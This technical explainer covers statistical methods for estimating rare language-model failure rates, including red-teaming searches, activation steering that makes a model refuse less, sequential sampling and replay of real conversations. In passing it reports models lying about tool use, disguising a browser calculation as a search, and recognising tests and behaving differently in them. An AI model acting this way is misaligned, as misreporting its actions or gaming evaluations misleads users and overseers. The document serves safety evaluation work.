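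| Severity | DeepSeek-V3.2, errors per million queries | Ministral-14B, errors per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 or more | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or more | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or more | 501 | 752 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and its predecessor V3.1 show the same effect. Their slopes are 0.60 and 0.94 with separate thresholds, and the intervals are far apart, but the slopes differ by 0.006 with a shared threshold. The correlation between model size and slope also changes sign, from −0.56 when each model has its own threshold to 0.84 when every model's threshold is 1.5. Larger models therefore have heavier tails with separate thresholds and lighter tails with the shared one.

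With the same threshold for every model, Wang still found clearly different slopes in 22 pairs of models at 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, but only 2 at 3.0. The models probably differ in how their moderate and substantial errors are distributed, but there is little evidence that the distributions of their most severe errors differ.

### A checklist for tail-index claims

Readers can apply these checks to a published claim, and researchers can use them to plan a study.

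1. **Find the limits of the score.** A score with a maximum cannot have a positive index. For probabilities, fit the logits or use a method that allows a negative index, and state the scale next to every estimate.
2. **Compare the simpler numbers first.** Give intervals for the differences in mean and CVaR. If those already separate the models, the index may add little to the choice between them.
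3. **Count exceedances instead of prompts.** With k exceedances per model, the smallest difference that an ordinary test can reliably detect is about 4(1 + ξ)/√k.
4. **Treat both models alike.** Choose the threshold by a rule fixed in advance, and check that the result does not depend on giving each model a different one.
5. **Show the estimates across a range of thresholds.** They should agree, within their margins of error, at every threshold above the chosen one. Agreement between close neighbours means little because they share most of their data.
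6. **Inspect the fit.** Draw a quantile plot as well as running a test, because a test with many thousands of exceedances can reject a curve that is good enough for the purpose.
7. **Read the most extreme answers.** If they are a mixture of code, formatting faults and real failures, separate them before fitting a curve.
8. **Test the difference directly.** If the models answered the same prompts, resample whole prompts and refit both models each time. Kotawala, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that a common shortcut for planning paired comparisons gives half the sample size needed when two models are close.
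9. **Count every attempt.** Report how many pairs, thresholds and scales the study tried, and confirm an isolated success on new prompts.
10. **Translate the index into consequences.** Compare the predicted 99.9% quantiles, or the expected number of answers above a recognisably severe score. If these are about the same, a difference in ξ has little practical importance at that level.
11. **Put a limit on a negative result.** State the largest difference that the data cannot exclude. For Zhou's one comparable pair, it is about 0.25.

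## Estimating failures too rare for the test set

Fitting a tail requires hundreds of scores above a threshold, but a test may contain no examples of the failure that matters most. A chatbot can answer all 10,000 test prompts safely and still fail hundreds of thousands of times in a billion queries. Evaluators can estimate how often some of these unseen failures occur by extrapolating from near misses, sampling so that failures are more common, or replaying many real conversations, though each method estimates a different probability.

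### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose each answer fails independently with probability p. The chance that n answers contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 answers without a failure, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion queries. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need three million answers without a failure, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each. A single failure among n answers raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

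CVaR doesn't help here, because it is 0 at every level if all 10,000 answers score 0.

The limit of 3/n also depends on conditions that many tests don't meet. It applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. If the 10,000 answers are ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and failure depends entirely on the prompt, n is 1,000 and the limit is 3 in 1,000. If the judge detects only half the failures, the limit doubles.

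### Why finding failures does not give a rate

Developers also look for rare failures by *red teaming*, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Suppose an automated search tries 5,000 prompts, basing each on the most successful earlier ones, and finds 40 failures. The resulting 0.8% failure rate is specific to this search, and a more persistent search of the same model could reach 50%.

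Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic note that such searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong kinds of input or getting stuck on a mediocre solution. A search can show that a failure is possible and give developers an example to fix. To estimate the failure rate as well, the evaluator must know how much more likely the search was to try each input than a user would be.

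### Extrapolating from near misses

A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that one sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1% will usually seem safe when tried once but is far more dangerous than one with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more prompts.

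1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test prompts.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score is −3.8 when p is 10⁻²⁰, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%.
3. Sort the scores from the highest down. Treat the i-th highest as a score that a share i/(m + 1) of all prompts would exceed.
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores by least squares.
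5. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. (The published formula has the wrong sign for b.) Then convert ψ back to a probability.

The straight line assumes that ψ has an exponential tail, and so a tail index of zero. It also implies that if we write the highest elicitation probability as 10⁻ˣ, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies x by the same factor. In the example below, the first two rows come from the test and give a factor of 2/3. The other rows are forecasts.

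| Number of prompts | x | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

The same line gives the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a given threshold. It also helps estimate the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one answer, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very risky.

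To test the forecasts, the Anthropic team had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared its forecasts with results from 10,000 or more. As a baseline, they also fitted a normal curve to all the scores. The errors below are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors.

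| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 requests | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

A factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds, because the highest probabilities differed by many orders of magnitude between cases. When the team used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The results are good evidence that the largest scores predict the tail better than a curve fitted to all the scores. But a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of 6 cannot show that a model meets a precise limit.

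Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which can be calculated without sampling but excludes every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled 100 or more answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. Sampling takes a lot of compute, though, and 100 answers to a prompt will usually include none with the key term if the elicitation probability is well below 1%.

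The forecasts covered up to about three orders of magnitude more queries than the test, so nobody has checked them at a billion queries. The forecast probability also applies only to new prompts from the same source as the test prompts. The team did not study what happens when users or attackers change what they ask.

### When the forecast is too high or too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why these forecasts go wrong. One cause is the share assigned to each score in step 3. The method assumes that about 1 in 1,000 prompts would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores, but the true share, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about 1 in 1,780. The error is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, so the top of the line rises too steeply and the forecast tends to be too high. This matches the Anthropic team's results, in which only 34% of the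 forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were too low.

A conference abstract of this work, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, describes over-prediction as the safer direction in which to err. The full paper adds that over-prediction is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the shape of the tail and on how far the forecast extends. An evaluator can remove the average bias by assigning slightly different shares in step 3, but random error remains.

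The tail may also be curved. If it falls faster than an exponential, the straight line's forecasts are too high, and if it falls more slowly, they are too low. Schwarzer and Niekum found the largest average over-prediction on Detoxify's toxicity scores, which have a maximum that the line does not account for.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test contains no examples of a rare, risky kind of prompt. Suppose this kind makes up a share ε of all prompts. The chance that a test of M prompts contains none of them while N prompts in use contain at least one is

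(1 − ε)ᴹ × [1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ].

If ε, the fraction of prompts that are risky, is 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts contains no risky ones while a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. In that case, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary prompts, and fitting a line to them cannot reveal the risky kind.

Forecasts can also be far too low for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example with Qwen3-0.6B, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, but it shows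 that a forecast can fail badly even when it extends to only about eight times as many prompts.

They propose training the model itself so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error was a little over half as large. The approach is promising for developers who need repeated forecasts, but the largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters. They also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of real risk.

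### Importance sampling

Instead of extrapolating, an evaluator can make failures more common and then correct for having done so. *Importance sampling* draws answers from a second model, the *proposal*, which misbehaves more often than the target model. Let P(x) be the probability that the target gives answer x, let Q(x) be the proposal's probability of the same answer, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate from k answers is

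[h(x₁)P(x₁)/Q(x₁) + … + h(x_k)P(x_k)/Q(x_k)] / k.

Suppose the target fails on 1 in 10,000 answers to some prompt and the proposal fails on half of its answers, with the same mix of failures as the target. Every failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A sample of 500 answers from the proposal should contain about 250 failures, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5% of its value. Direct sampling would need five million answers to be as precise, and 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

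Angell and colleagues built their proposals by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the numbers inside a model as it generates text. In their main experiment, the vector made the model less likely to refuse. Stronger steering produces more failures but also moves the proposal further from the target, so they blended the steered model with the original or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings.

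They compared the results with their 10,000 direct samples for each harmful request. Importance sampling was about as accurate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The saving is far smaller than in the ideal case because the weights vary between answers. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failures, so estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as one in a million for one request to Phi-4, are largely unchecked.

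The main danger is that the proposal may rarely produce some kinds of failure. Suppose the target has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The proposal produces the first kind half of the time and the second only once in 100,000 answers. With 500 samples, the second kind is absent 99.5% of the time, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining 0.5% of cases, one answer with a weight of 5 raises the estimate to about 100 times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average but usually too low, and a typical sample gives no sign of the error.

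Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested how well proposals reproduce the target's own failures. They generated a billion short responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million to each of 20 prompts. They then chose 21 combinations of a prompt and a simple behaviour, such as swearing or mentioning goblins, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The large sample gave them an accurate estimate of each probability and real examples to compare with every method's output.

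No method produced output close to the real examples with few model runs. Special instructions and steering needed fewer runs but stopped improving after about 100,000, when their output was still very different from the real examples. Training a proposal on real examples eventually worked better, but it took about a million runs to catch up with the other methods. A million direct samples would contain about 100 instances of a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000, enough to estimate its rate to within about 10% without a proposal. Proposals that were closer to the real examples also gave more accurate probability estimates.

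Importance sampling gives a probability over sampled answers to one fixed prompt. To get a rate for a service, an evaluator must average the estimates over prompts that represent its users. Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest elicitation probability among unseen prompts, with good results. However, they split their paraphrased requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides of the split. This made the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

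### Sequential sampling

When failures vary in severity, an evaluator can approach a rare failure in stages. Eshra and colleagues did this with RareTrap, a method they used to measure runaway and repetitive answers.

1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from a specified distribution and score the model's answers.
2. Find the score that separates the worst 10% from the rest, and keep the 100 prompts in that group.
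3. Make small random changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the new answer is still beyond the cut-off. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts that represent the worst tenth.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new prompts until at least a tenth of the answers reach the target severity.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

Let F₁, F₂, …, F_m be increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, with F_m the failure of interest. The last step uses the identity

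P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F_m given F_{m−1}).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the failure was an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the answers exceeded 878 tokens, a tenth of those exceeded 1,719, and a tenth of those exceeded 8,118. In the last group, 33.5% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

The estimate took 3,700 answers. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one such failure on average, with a 29% chance of producing none. If the prompts in each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 answers to match that precision. The actual advantage over direct sampling is smaller because the altered prompts resemble one another.

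Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models. They report that when at least a tenth of the prompts cause the failure, the method stops after ordinary counting and can need as few as 200 answers. Rarer failures took 1,900 to 3,700. In four cases the researchers also sampled prompts directly, and each time the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these four cases cover.

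The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Length and repetition can be scored this way, but Xun and colleagues point out that many behaviours can't. For example, an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't. Sequential sampling can also miss a failure whose triggers look nothing like the prompts that score badly in the early stages.

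The estimated probability applies to the prompt distribution that the evaluator chose. In this study, the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the result for Claude does not mean that 1 in 3,000 real queries causes a runaway answer. The estimate is useful for comparing models on the same distribution, or one model before and after a fix.

### Replaying real conversations

A company with an existing service can test a new model on what its users have written. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a method called Deployment Simulation.

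1. Sample recent conversations and remove information that identifies users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Use automated graders to label the responses, and count each kind of misbehaviour.
5. After release, repeat the count on real traffic to check the forecast.

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as fabricating facts or lying about tool use. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. These forecasts were much more accurate than the extrapolations above, but the failures were also much more common.

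OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A sample of 600,000 messages would have a 95% chance of containing at least one failure at that rate, by the formula for tests without failures. A million messages would have a 10% chance of containing a failure that occurs once in ten million messages.

Detecting an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than counting a known one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing at least one. With about 700,000 responses, this gave a detection threshold of about 1 in 35,000 responses, or 20 expected occurrences.

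Some of their forecasts missed by far more than the median error. In "calculator hacking", a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. Such errors should be easier to fix than those caused by changes in what users ask.

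A simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, did about as well overall. Deployment Simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It was more useful when behaviour changed, and was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as registered in advance, but the team revised them after the release. No member of the team had looked at the real rates before the revision, so the comparison is still fair, though the forecasts were not strictly made before release.

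Real conversations have another advantage, because models often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently in them. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones, 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all the examples from conventional evaluations as tests.

This method estimates a probability for the next response in recent ChatGPT conversations. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It also cannot represent new uses that a more capable model will attract. Researchers outside OpenAI can replay public conversations instead. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

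Williams and colleagues suggest extending the method to rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, and the developer replays 100,000 of these and 100,000 of the others. If the risky group produces 50 failures and the other group none, the estimated overall rate is 0.01 × 50/100,000, or 1 in 200,000. But the other 99% of conversations could have a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, which would make the overall rate about seven times the estimate. Oversampling therefore lowers the upper limit on the overall rate only if the developer has good evidence that the filter misses very few failures.

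### Choosing a method

The right method depends on how rare the failure is, what access the evaluator has and how many answers the budget allows.

| Method | What the probability refers to | Access needed | Answers used | Rarity reached in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | Prompts like those in the test | Queries only | 3/p to rule out a rate of p | Limited by budget |
| Extrapolation | New prompts from the same source | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | 100 to 1,000 prompts | About 1 in 100,000 prompts |
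| Importance sampling | Answers to one fixed prompt | Model weights | 500 to 1,000 per prompt, plus the cost of the proposal | About 1 in 10,000 answers |
| Sequential sampling | A specified distribution of prompts | Queries and a graded score | 1,900 to 3,700 | About 1 in 4,000 prompts |
| Replay | Next responses in recent conversations | Conversation records | Hundreds of thousands | About 1 in 200,000 messages |

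Direct counting is best when it is practical, because it needs the fewest assumptions. Estimating a rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or 100,000 answers if the rate is 1 in 1,000. For a developer with conversation records, replay is usually the best place to start, because the probability it estimates is closest to the failure rate in actual use.

For rarer failures, the choice of method depends on the cause. If a known prompt might occasionally produce a terrible answer, importance sampling suits an evaluator who has the model's weights. If the concern is an unusual prompt and the evaluator can only send queries, sequential sampling works when failures can be graded by severity. Of these methods, only extrapolation gives an estimate for prompts more extreme than any in the sample, but its forecasts need wide error margins. It can be combined with importance sampling, which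 estimates elicitation probabilities with less computation than repeated direct sampling.

Before relying on any of these methods for an unseen failure, the evaluator should try it on a similar failure that is common enough to measure directly. With 30,000 prompts, for example, the evaluator can fit a line to 1,000 of them, forecast the highest elicitation probability among the other 29,000, and repeat this with different random splits. Even if every forecast is accurate, a dangerous kind of prompt absent from all 30,000 could make up 1 in 10,000 queries, or 100,000 in a billion.
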